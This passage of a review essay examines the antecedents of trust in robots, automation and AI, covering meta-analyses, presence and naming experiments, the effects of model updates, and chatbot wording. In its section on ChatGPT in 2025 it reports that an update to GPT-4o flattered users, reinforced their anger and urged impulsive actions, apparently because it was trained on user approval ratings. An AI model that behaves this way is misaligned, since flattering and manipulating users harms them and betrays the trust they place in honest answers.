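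Hancock, Schaefer and Chen worked on both the robot and the automation analyses. They probably coded the studies in similar ways, which would make the two sets of results look alike. The gap between robots and automation is therefore less likely to come from coding differences than a gap between either of them and AI, which Yu analysed independently. But if the team tended to drop minus signs, the error could have affected both of their analyses.

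Any robot studies in the automation pool would bring the two averages closer together. Suppose that all 16 correlational studies of automation measured machine factors, and that 4 of them concerned robots and averaged 0.24. The other 12 would then average 0.47, and the gap between robots and other automation would be 0.23 instead of 0.17.

These influences work in different directions, and researchers have measured few of them, so nobody can correct the published averages for them. Experiments that keep the task the same and change only the machine avoid most of these influences.

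### Trust between people as a yardstick

Research on trust between people offers an outside comparison. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 338 studies from 1974 to 2018, all of adults, and used much the same three categories as the robot analysis. Of the 2,185 effects, 2,125 were correlations and 60 came from experiments. About 90% of the correlations concerned how trustworthy someone considered another person, such as a teammate, a manager or a subordinate.

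The table compares the average correlations before any correction for measurement error. The AI column includes both study designs.

| Factors | People | Robots | Automation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee (the person or machine) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Trustor | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Context | 0.28 | 0.11 | too few studies | 0.50 (social influence only) |

For trustee factors, human trustees rank between robots and automation. If the differences came from the kind of trustee, one would expect robots to be in the middle, because a robot that moves and speaks has more in common with a person than a cockpit alarm does. The order makes more sense if much of the difference comes from how researchers chose and ran the studies.

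Trustor factors have a clearly higher average for people than for any of the machines. Someone's personality and circumstances may matter more when the trustee is human, but the way the studies were done may also have raised the average. Many took place at work, where the same employee may have rated both their own engagement and their manager. Subordinates' engagement correlated with trust in their supervisor at 0.52, and a generally contented employee would score high on both.

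Researchers have also focused on different factors. Trustor factors account for about 40% of the correlations in the study of people, and trustee factors for about 22%. In the robot data, 41 of the 69 correlations (59%) concern the robot and only 17 (25%) concern the human. With so few results, an important human factor could easily be missing from the robot average.

The strongest correlations with trust in another person were for belonging to the same group (0.57), the trustee's transparency (0.48), shared mental models, or a common understanding of the work (0.42), and the trustee's expertise (0.41). Comparing single factors gives a more mixed picture than comparing groups:

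- A general propensity to trust correlates at 0.22 with trust in people and at 0.21 with trust in AI, which is practically the same.
- The trustee's performance correlates at 0.28 for people, 0.34 for robots and 0.23 for AI.
- Transparency correlates at 0.48 for people but only 0.25 for AI. The AI figure comes mostly from experiments, so the difference may not be about AI.
- Group membership correlates at 0.57 for people. The robot pool has only four such correlations, from two studies, and they average 0.27.

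As with machines, the experiments on trust between people produced a different ranking from the correlations. Only reputation (d = 0.37) and closeness between the two people (d = 0.22) had significant effects. Group membership, which ranked first in the correlations, had a non-significant effect (d = 0.21).

The size of the difference between the experimental groups can't explain a drop that large. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.57 converts to a d of 1.39, more than six times the experimental result. If membership is either yes or no, members and non-members are always at least two standard deviations apart on that variable, so experimenters can't have made the difference too small. A better explanation is that people who belong to the same group outside the laboratory usually also know each other and have worked together. Strangers divided into two groups by an experimenter have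 none of that history. Hancock and colleagues call the result surprising and note that the two figures at least point in the same direction.

The study of people has the same classification problem as the robot research. Its introduction lists culture as a contextual factor, but its results report it as a trustor factor, with a correlation of 0.22. Since even a single article can put culture in two categories, small differences between the categories in separate meta-analyses don't mean much.

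### Whether the questionnaires measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume that "trust" means roughly the same in each pool. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, examined this assumption for automation and robots. They selected the most cited and best validated questionnaires and matched factors that research groups had named differently. They then pooled the regression models from experiments that used multi-factor questionnaires. They conclude that the results converge on one structure of trust, in which much the same beliefs are related in much the same way for both kinds of machine.

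Two studies in the 2011 robot pool fit this conclusion. Li, Rau and Li measured trust in a robot with an adapted questionnaire about trust in automation. In another study, they used part of a questionnaire about communication in relationships. The robot's personality correlated with trust at 0.70 in the first study and 0.73 in the second. The choice of questionnaire seems to have made little difference, although two studies by one team are weak evidence.

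Razin and Feigh's conclusion is best supported for good questionnaires, because those are what they selected. They also found that many researchers write their own questions or ask only one, such as how much the participant trusts the robot. The meta-analyses also include such studies, and the answers participants gave in them may not have the same structure.

Single questions also distort Yu's correction for measurement error, which gives them a reliability of 1, as though they contained no error. The corrected correlations are therefore too low wherever researchers asked only one question. For longer questionnaires, Yu used Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer related questions. Razin and Feigh point out that alpha assumes every question reflects trust equally well, which is rarely true, and that it usually understates the reliability of a questionnaire that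 measures one thing. Where it does, the corrected correlations are too high. The two errors partly cancel out, but not necessarily to the same extent for every antecedent.

Trust in robots and trust in automation can share a structure but have different causes. Razin and Feigh studied what people believe about a machine, such as whether it seems friendly, and deliberately left out the features that produce those beliefs. A pilot may trust both an alarm and a bomb-disposal robot because they seem dependable. The pilot could believe this about the alarm after a month without false warnings, and about the robot after watching it move slowly and carefully around a bomb.

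## Experiments that change only the machine or its name

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns helicopter pilots to receive weather warnings from either a robot or a chatbot, and both give the same warnings, including the same four false ones. Only the machine or chance can then explain a difference in trust between the groups. Comparing separate meta-analyses can't isolate the machine's effect, because the studies they pool also differ in tasks, error rates and questionnaires. Yu's comparison of robotic, virtual and embedded AI has the same weakness, since different teams ran those studies on different tasks.

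These experiments need to keep the task the same because the task can affect how much an error reduces trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks that involved either delivering materials or gathering information. A scripted failure reduced trust less in the delivery task, and an apology afterwards restored more of it. Someone comparing studies of delivery robots with studies of chatbots, which only supply information, could therefore conclude that people forgive robots more easily, even if the task caused the whole difference.

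### Average trust and the cost of an error

The experiment with the weather warnings could show which machine the pilots trust more. With two more groups, who get no false warnings, it could also show whether errors reduce trust more for one machine than for the other. Only the result about errors would show that trust in the two machines has different antecedents. Here is an invented set of results, with trust rated from 1 to 7:

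| | No false warnings | Four false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Chatbot | 4.9 | 3.1 |

On average, the pilots trust the robot more (5.0 against 4.0). False warnings also cost the chatbot more trust than they cost the robot:

(4.9 − 3.1) − (5.5 − 4.5) = 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8

Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. If the chatbot had scored 3.9 with false warnings, the pilots would still have trusted the robot more, but the errors would have lowered trust in each machine by exactly one point, and the interaction would have been zero. Conversely, two machines can have the same average trust score even when errors greatly reduce trust in one and barely affect it in the other.

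The limits of the rating scale can also produce an interaction. If the scale starts at 1 and pilots rate a chatbot at 2 before it makes any errors, its score can fall by only one point, however badly it performs. Errors would then seem to matter less for the chatbot because pilots already had little trust in it.

Meta-analysts can easily mix up the two results. For example, part of the 2011 evidence on proximity is really a difference in average trust between the robot and the computer agent in one experiment.

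### A robot in the room or a face on a screen

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had 113 people discuss their health habits with a machine that asked questions aloud and took typed answers. The conversation took 10 to 15 minutes and covered exercise, diet, flossing and more sensitive matters, such as whether the person had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

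The robot was a humanoid called Pearl. Some participants had it in the room and others saw it on live video. The rest talked to an animated copy, either on a computer monitor or projected onto a large screen.

| Machine | People | Trustworthiness | Words disclosed about bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated copy on a monitor | 19 | 3.64 | 28.6 |
| Animated copy on a large screen | 19 | 3.89 | 22.6 |
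| Robot on live video | 38 | 4.04 | 16.3 |
| Robot in the room | 37 | 4.33 | 15.7 |

Powers and colleagues tested trustworthiness only together with five other traits, including competence and sociability. On the six traits combined, people rated the robot significantly higher than the animated copy, and the robot in the room significantly higher than the robot on video.

The published standard errors allow a rough test of trustworthiness alone. The two robot conditions scored 0.42 points higher than the two animated ones, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors, which is just enough to be significant. The robot in the room scored 0.29 points higher than the robot on video, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. The experiment therefore supports a modest trust advantage for the robot but doesn't show that being in the same room increases it.

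People rated the robots as more trustworthy but revealed least about their bad behaviour to them. If disclosure is a sign of social trust, as in many of the studies of children, these adults trusted the animated copy more. Powers and colleagues suggest instead that people worry more about being judged when a robot is listening. If they are right, disclosure is a poor measure of trust for comparing machines with and without a body.

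The conditions also differed in a few ways besides the body. The animated head on the monitor was little more than half as wide as the robot's. The paper describes lip movements matched to the voice only for the robot. In half of the robot conversations, the robot was supposed to drive up to the participant at the start, but sometimes failed to.

People also remembered less of what they heard from the robot than from its animated copy. When asked what it had said about keeping the mind active, they recalled an average of 2.5 activities after talking to the animated copy, 2.0 after talking to the robot on video and 1.4 after talking to the robot in the room. If a robot distracts people so much that they miss some of its advice, they may also miss some of its mistakes, and its errors would appear to do less damage to trust in experiments.

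In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) came closer to changing only the robot's physical presence. Participants moved books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both conditions, but when it was in the room they were more likely to carry out an unusual instruction and kept further away from it. Adding 3-D information to the video did not remove these differences.

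The team used the unusual instruction to study trust, but people may also comply because refusing feels awkward. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a coach repeatedly urged participants to continue a visual search task after they had asked to stop. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot (Nao) or a modified Roomba, and was either in the room or on live video. People obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, though they obeyed the person more. The robot's physical presence and its likeness to a human had only weak effects.

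Research teams also disagree about whether the robot has to be nearby. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a robot on user perceptions*, found that people reacted differently to a robot and an animated character, and concluded that they would react much the same way to a real robot elsewhere as to one in the room. *The benefit of being physically present*, Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments, supports Bainbridge and colleagues instead, finding that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen. Li judged the direction of the results but did not pool the effect sizes, so the survey doesn't show how large the advantage is.

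A robot also did better than an ordinary tablet computer. In *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), either a robot or a tablet instructed 65 people to answer health questions, do some simple physical tests and try a relaxation exercise. Those with the robot reported more trust and enjoyment, spoke and smiled more, and were more likely to do the relaxation exercise. The smiling suggests that some of the advantage came from novelty, which might wear off after a few weeks.

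The experiments by Powers, Bainbridge and Mann and their colleagues, which *Evolving Trust in Robots* cites, are reasonable evidence that people tend to trust a robot in the room somewhat more than a machine on a screen. But none of the three teams reports varying how often the machine was wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether reliability matters more for one machine than for another.

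Many other experiments on "robots" do not involve an actual robot. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on how people's unease about almost-human machines affects their trust. Fourteen of the studies used still images of robots, and only seven used physical ones. Photographs can test the effect of a robot's appearance, but not of physical behaviour such as standing too close or dropping something.

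### One system under six names

Researchers can also keep the machine the same and change only its name. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments of this kind, mostly with British participants.

In one experiment, each of 397 people rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "decision support system", without any description of a particular machine. The terms explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the machine seemed and 36% in how tangible it seemed. They explained less of the variation in how competent (18%), controllable (14%), humanlike (14%) and complex (11%) it seemed. When the same people judged whether the machine would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference. Langer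 and colleagues suggest that comparing any machine with a human may make people think of it simply as "not a human".

The other experiment, with 622 people, measured trust. Participants read one of two short stories, taken from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, about a decision made without human intervention. In one, the system told a factory worker called Chris which machine component to check, based on how often parts had worn out. In the other, it judged Chris's performance at a customer service centre from the content and tone of his calls. Langer and colleagues used six names for the system, or replaced it with a human manager. They asked one question about trust, with answers from 1 to 7.

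| Name | Competence (1 to 5) | Trust: judging calls | Trust: assigning checks | Difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 | 2.46 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 2.62 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 | 2.09 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 | 0.93 |
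| Human manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 | 0.77 |

The competence ratings come from the first experiment, so different people gave them.

For judging calls, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence", a difference of about one standard deviation. This is larger than the average effect of machine factors in the experiments on robots, automation or AI. It is also the largest of the 15 pairwise differences between the six names. The participants knew almost nothing else about the system, so the name probably mattered more to them than it would to someone who had used the system for a month.

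The names also affect the meta-analyses, which often use the same words as search terms. If two teams test the same software under different names, their studies can be pooled separately, and participants' reactions to the names will look like a difference between technologies.

In this experiment, the effect of the type of task, an environmental factor, also depended on the system's name. Moving from judging calls to assigning checks raised trust by 2.46 points when the system was called "artificial intelligence" but by only 0.93 when it was called a statistical model. After adjusting for participants' interest in technology, this interaction is 1.44 points with a standard error of 0.37, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

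Langer and colleagues mention a significant interaction only for the statistical model, but their regression table also shows one of 0.78 points for "algorithm". Their text also misleadingly reports higher trust "overall" for "algorithm", "robot" and the statistical model than for "artificial intelligence". Because of how they set up the regression, those comparisons apply only to judging calls. Averaged over both tasks, trust is only about 0.2 points higher for "algorithm" than for "artificial intelligence", which is roughly the standard error of that difference.

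Across the six names, competence ratings correlate at −0.87 with trust in judging calls and at 0.86 with trust in assigning checks. When the most extreme name, "statistical model", is excluded, the correlations are −0.66 and 0.75. This is weak evidence, because there are only six averages and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers do. Still, a name that suggests a capable machine may raise trust when the machine schedules maintenance and lower it when the machine judges people. Yu's average for perceived ability combines many tasks, so it would hide this difference. People may also think that AI is generally capable but doubt that it can judge the tone of a phone call.

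Fairness ratings also changed with the name, but ratings of procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal, did not. Langer and colleagues measured trust and fairness with one question each and procedural justice with seven, so the name's effects on those seven questions may have cancelled out.

The choice of name could also have changed the conclusion of Lee's study, which found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager when the task was assigning work. For the same task, Langer and colleagues found no significant difference between the manager and a "robot" or "computer program", but significantly less trust for the other four names, including "algorithm", the word Lee had used. Some of this split only reflects which results reached significance, since "robot" and "artificial intelligence" differ by just 0.20 points on that task, less than one standard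 error.

A label can also describe a machine's quality. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and then evaluated three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and raised their humanlike trust in it, especially their belief that it was benevolent.

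### Changing the machine and its errors together

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a robot, conventional automation and AI while also varying their reliability. Four experiments from those years come close. One reason for the shortage may be the number of people required. With n people in each of four groups, and a standard deviation of s within groups, the standard errors are:

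- s / √n for the gap in average trust between two machines
- 2s / √n for the interaction

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average gap, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average gap of the same size. An experiment needs about 500 people, or 125 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation. It needs about 2,000 for an interaction of a quarter of a standard deviation, while Powers and colleagues had 113 participants.

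Measuring each person's trust before and after an error requires fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the two ratings correlate at 0.6, about 100 people are enough to detect an interaction of half a standard deviation. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* used repeated ratings with about 40 people and three versions of a robot's display. The change in trust after a failure did not differ significantly between the versions (F = 0.54), but with only about 14 people per version, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Unexpectedly, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after the failure, so this experiment is weak evidence of how errors normally affect trust.

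In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, the researchers varied errors and politeness with two types of robot, each doing its own task. Each robot got its highest trust ratings when it was polite and made no errors. The researchers analysed the two robots separately, so they did not test whether errors reduced trust more for one than for the other. Such a test would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the task changed along with the robot.

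*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports interactions between the type of agent and the cues people used to judge it, based on nearly 20,000 judgements. Participants estimated how confident another person or a robot was in its decisions. They attributed more confidence to the robot (54.2 against 45.7), although the two performed identically. The difficulty of the decision affected their estimates almost twice as strongly for the person, while slow responses lowered the estimates about a quarter more for the robot. People can evidently weigh the same evidence differently for different agents. However, the study measured perceived confidence rather than trust, and it compared a robot with a person, so it does not show whether a robot and an alarm would differ.

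*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of an interaction between a chatbot's stated identity and the accuracy of its advice. Community health workers received correct and incorrect advice from chatbots with different identities. When the chatbot represented the health department, the workers accepted 90.5% of its correct advice and 9.1% of its incorrect advice. When it presented itself as a friend, they accepted 90% of the incorrect advice and, judging from the published difference of −15 points, 75% of the correct advice.

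Accuracy mattered significantly more for the health department's chatbot than for a neutral one (p = 0.040). The apparent opposite effect for the friend chatbot was not significant (p = 0.095). All the machines were chatbots, so the result concerns a chatbot's identity, not its technology. The percentages also appear to come from very small counts. For example, accepting one wrong answer out of 11 gives 9.1%.

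## Systems that learn and change their behaviour

A comparison of trust in two machines assumes that each machine stays the same while people use it. This is usually true of a cockpit alarm, but a chatbot's developer can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. The three-part scheme lists factors at one moment, and most of the robot studies behind it measured trust only once.

In *Why do users trust algorithms?*, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 72 articles and found that researchers had mostly treated trust as the result of a single encounter. They separate initial trust from trust over time, partly because learning algorithms change their behaviour. Citing Glikson and Woolley's review, they also report that trust in robots tends to start low and grow with experience, while trust in chatbots and embedded AI tends to start high and fall when the machine proves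 less intelligent than people expected.

If so, a questionnaire given after ten minutes measures trust in robots at its lowest and trust in chatbots at its highest, and the ranking could be different a month later. But the short experiments on physical presence don't fit this pattern very well, because participants trusted robots somewhat more than machines on a screen from the start.

### A more reliable system that lets more errors through

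Suppose an office uses an AI system to read 100 invoices a week. It misreads 10, all of them handwritten. The clerk has learned to check every handwritten invoice and so catches every error. An update then cuts the errors to 5. The new version reads handwriting perfectly but misreads some invoices in foreign currencies, which the clerk has learned not to check.

| | Before the update | After the update |
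|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 5 |
| Reliability | 90% | 95% |
| Errors the clerk catches | 10 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 5 |

The clerk had good evidence for trusting the foreign-currency readings, but it was about a version the office no longer uses. The clerk also can't easily notice the problem. Someone who used to find 10 errors a week and now finds none will probably conclude that the system has become perfect, and trust it more.

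### Bansal and colleagues' experiment

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment on updates of this kind. It gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now in its predictions about those patients.

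In the experiment, online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label or ask for a perfect check. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and a check earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves, only where Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares.

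Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update added no new errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to mislabel objects it had previously labelled correctly. These players scored lower than those whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

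The payments made this result fairly likely. A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over 75 objects. Accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents, more than the entire gain. With a smaller penalty, even the update that introduced new errors might have raised scores.

The same payments can be used to value the invoice update. Suppose the system misreads 10 of 20 handwritten invoices before the update and 5 of 10 foreign-currency invoices after it. The clerk earns $3.20 a week before the update. Afterwards, the clerk earns $2.20 a week with the old checking habits, or $3.60 after learning to check foreign-currency invoices instead of handwritten ones.

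Bansal and colleagues measured scores rather than trust, but they usefully define trust as a separate yes-or-no judgement about each kind of input. A clerk who trusts the system with typed invoices but not with handwritten ones cannot easily express this on a seven-point scale, and an update can make the judgement wrong without changing the clerk's rating.

They also propose a compatibility score:

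compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

For the invoices this is 85/90, or about 94%. Bansal and colleagues found much lower scores when they trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained one version on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct answers. An update to a mature product would probably disrupt less, because 200 examples is very few.

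Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train for:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ gives a more compatible update. Some improvement in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could reduce it a lot. The fuller paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, reports that the method can produce more compatible updates that are still accurate.

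### Judging whether an update helped

Players in Bansal and colleagues' study saw the result of every decision, but users often have to judge an update from one or two demonstrations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well 280 people did this. Participants corrected a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent received an update, and most participants chose whether to keep it. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

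Some participants compared the old and new versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected, while others compared them on a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most there. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group made the right choice 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 72.7% for the second group.

People who saw the familiar board correctly judged 89.8% of the updates that improved the agent there, but they were wrong to generalise from that board. The clerk would make the same mistake by testing the new invoice system on handwriting. People also found the two kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying, so a developer could not find the problem by asking users whether they felt well informed.

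Solomon and colleagues measured trust only at the end, by letting participants choose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. Among participants who had seen contrasting boards, those who chose the agent had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. The method would be hard to use with a chatbot, because the researchers could calculate each version's score on every board, and nobody can do that for every possible conversation.

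Telling people that a system has been updated may by itself affect their trust in it. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and colleagues in which a notice that a model had been updated could help restore trust after failures. The notice would count as an antecedent of trust even if the update had fixed nothing.

### ChatGPT in 2025

OpenAI made two disputed changes to ChatGPT in 2025. The first, in April, was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company had not announced it because it expected the change to be subtle.

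Before release, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

In the three-part scheme, an agreeable manner is an attribute of the machine. ChatGPT's manner changed while its name stayed the same, so surveys of trust in ChatGPT on 20 April and 26 April would have concerned systems that behaved differently. Two people surveyed on the same day might also have met different behaviour, because what ChatGPT remembered about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, according to OpenAI.

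OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". That is plausible, but neither post reports measurements of trust. OpenAI's user trials track ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Their favourable results in April are a good reason not to treat early approval as lasting trust.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

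Users could not always tell which model they were talking to, even while GPT-4o was available. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. A trust rating given after such a switch covers more than one model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the August protest over GPT-4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical uses, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. This knowledge could lose its value even if the replacement was better on average.

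Some of the lost trust was in OpenAI. One user told its chief executive that removing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". A company's decision to withdraw a product would fit better under context than under machine factors.

The posts Lai analysed came from only 381 accounts that had used the protest's hashtag, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) used a broader sample of 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1. People complained about lost features, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour, so no single factor explains the reaction.

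These figures measure sentiment, which can change when different people start posting. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, but the number of posts in the analysis also rose from 119 to 2,253. Many of the posts came from people who wanted to try the model and couldn't get access. Sentiment could have worsened this much even if no existing DeepSeek user changed their mind.

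It is also unclear how much GPT-5's manner differed from GPT-4o's. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which set out to test such claims, found no published study that had measured this difference. A study that tracked both the model's behaviour and the same people's trust through a model change would be much more informative than any of these collections of posts.

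### Models of trust that include time

Hoff and Bashir offer an alternative to the three-part scheme, dividing trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust. The clerk's general willingness to trust software is dispositional. Accepting more readings during a busy week is situational. The habit of checking only handwriting is learned, and it is the part the update made wrong. The division shows which part of the clerk's trust is out of date but doesn't predict how quickly the clerk will correct it.

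*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a model that separates the cues a machine provides from the user's perceptions of them. These perceptions lead to attitudes and behaviour, much as in Lee and See's framework, and the results of using the machine then change the perceptions. The model predicts that general beliefs about AI strongly affect first impressions but matter less as people learn about the particular system.

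The model is verbal, but a weighted average can illustrate this prediction. Suppose the clerk begins with a general belief that software reads 80% of invoices correctly, and gives this belief as much weight as 10 observed invoices. After n invoices, the belief's share of the total weight is

10 / (10 + n)

which is 50% after 10 invoices and 10% after 90. If the system has read 90 foreign-currency invoices without an error, the clerk now expects it to read (8 + 90)/100 = 98% of them correctly.

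After the update, the system misreads half of them. Even if the clerk eventually hears about every error, the estimate after m more invoices is

(98 + 0.5m) / (100 + m)

Under the payments used by Bansal and colleagues, accepting a reading without checking it is no longer worthwhile once the clerk's estimate falls below 80%. The estimate takes 60 invoices to fall that far, which means six weeks and about 30 errors. A new clerk with the same general belief but no experience of the system would be down to 65% after one week. The first clerk's long experience made their trust more accurate before the update but slower to correct afterwards.

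Announcing the update could shorten the delay. If the clerk knew about the update and disregarded the old version's record, the estimate would return to 80% immediately, and the general belief would regain its full weight. General beliefs should therefore predict trust more strongly just after an announced update than just before it. Researchers could test this prediction quite easily.

People's trust may change much faster than a weighted average would. The Air Force researchers describe "all-or-none thinking", the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an argument that changes in trust depend on what users expected as well as on what happened. If so, an error on a foreign-currency invoice should reduce the clerk's trust more than an error on a handwritten one, because the clerk expected no errors on foreign-currency invoices.

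The Air Force paper is theoretical and does not test its predictions. If it is right about general beliefs, most of the pooled studies measured these beliefs when they mattered most, because participants hardly knew the machine. The correlation between general beliefs and trust would be even lower among people who had used a system for months. But the model also predicts that general beliefs affect how people interpret new information, so their influence might not disappear completely.

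Testing such models requires repeated measurements. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people make a decision, see the AI's advice, revise the decision if they wish and then learn whether they and the AI were right. They rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision. An experimenter who updated the AI halfway through could see when trust changed and which errors came just before.

### Change as one more machine factor

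One could argue that the three-part scheme needs only one more entry. The 2011 list already includes a robot's predictability and adaptability, and researchers could add update frequency or Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score while keeping the three categories. This would cover some cases well. For example, people may trust a system less simply because it changes every month, even if they have never used it.

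The invoice example is harder to cover. The original update leaves 5 errors. A different update could also leave 5, but all on handwritten invoices that the old version read correctly.

| | New errors in foreign currencies | New errors in handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95% | 95% |
| Compatibility with the old version | 94% | 94% |
| Errors the clerk finds | 0 | 5 |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 0 |

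The two updates have the same reliability and compatibility, but only one lets errors through. That update also looks better to the clerk, who will probably trust it more, at least for the first few weeks. Adding compatibility to the list of machine factors would not help predict this difference.

Trust, which the scheme is meant to predict, differs between the two updates, as does the number of errors that get through. Trust may also change later without any change in the machine. When suppliers start to complain about wrong payments in foreign currencies, the clerk's trust will fall, although the system's reliability has been 95% since the day of the update.

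The scheme includes prior experience as a human factor, but in this example the effect of that experience depends on which errors the new version makes. Separate averages for human and machine factors leave out such interactions. The three categories are still useful for sorting antecedents, but to predict trust in a system that changes, researchers also need to record which version each person used, what they had learned from earlier versions and whether anyone told them about the update.

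## Systems that communicate in language

The wording of a chatbot's answer can affect how much people trust it. Suppose the helicopter pilot asks whether a letter from the tax office requires form A or form B, and the chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, but I think it's B." A cockpit alarm can't qualify its warnings like this, and the three-part scheme has no obvious place for the reply.

### One sentence in three places

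The reply fits the 2011 scheme in at least three places.

| Place in the scheme | Reason for putting the reply there |
|---|---|
| Robot: performance | It warns the pilot that the answer may be wrong. |
| Robot: attributes | It makes the chatbot seem modest, and the word "I" may make it seem more like a person. |
| Environment: team collaboration | It is communication. |

Hancock and colleagues put communication under team collaboration. *Framing Factors* (Cameron, Aitken and colleagues, 2015), a review of how researchers have studied the 2011 factors, lists it there too. This grouping makes sense for a military team where the robot is one of several members, but it makes less sense for a chatbot, since users see little of it except its words. Hancock and colleagues also did not include "communication" among the 21 terms they paired with "robot" and "trust" in their second search, so they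 could easily have missed studies of it.

Cameron and colleagues list transparency as a performance factor, so a researcher who described the chatbot's reply as transparency would move the same reply from the environment group to the machine group.

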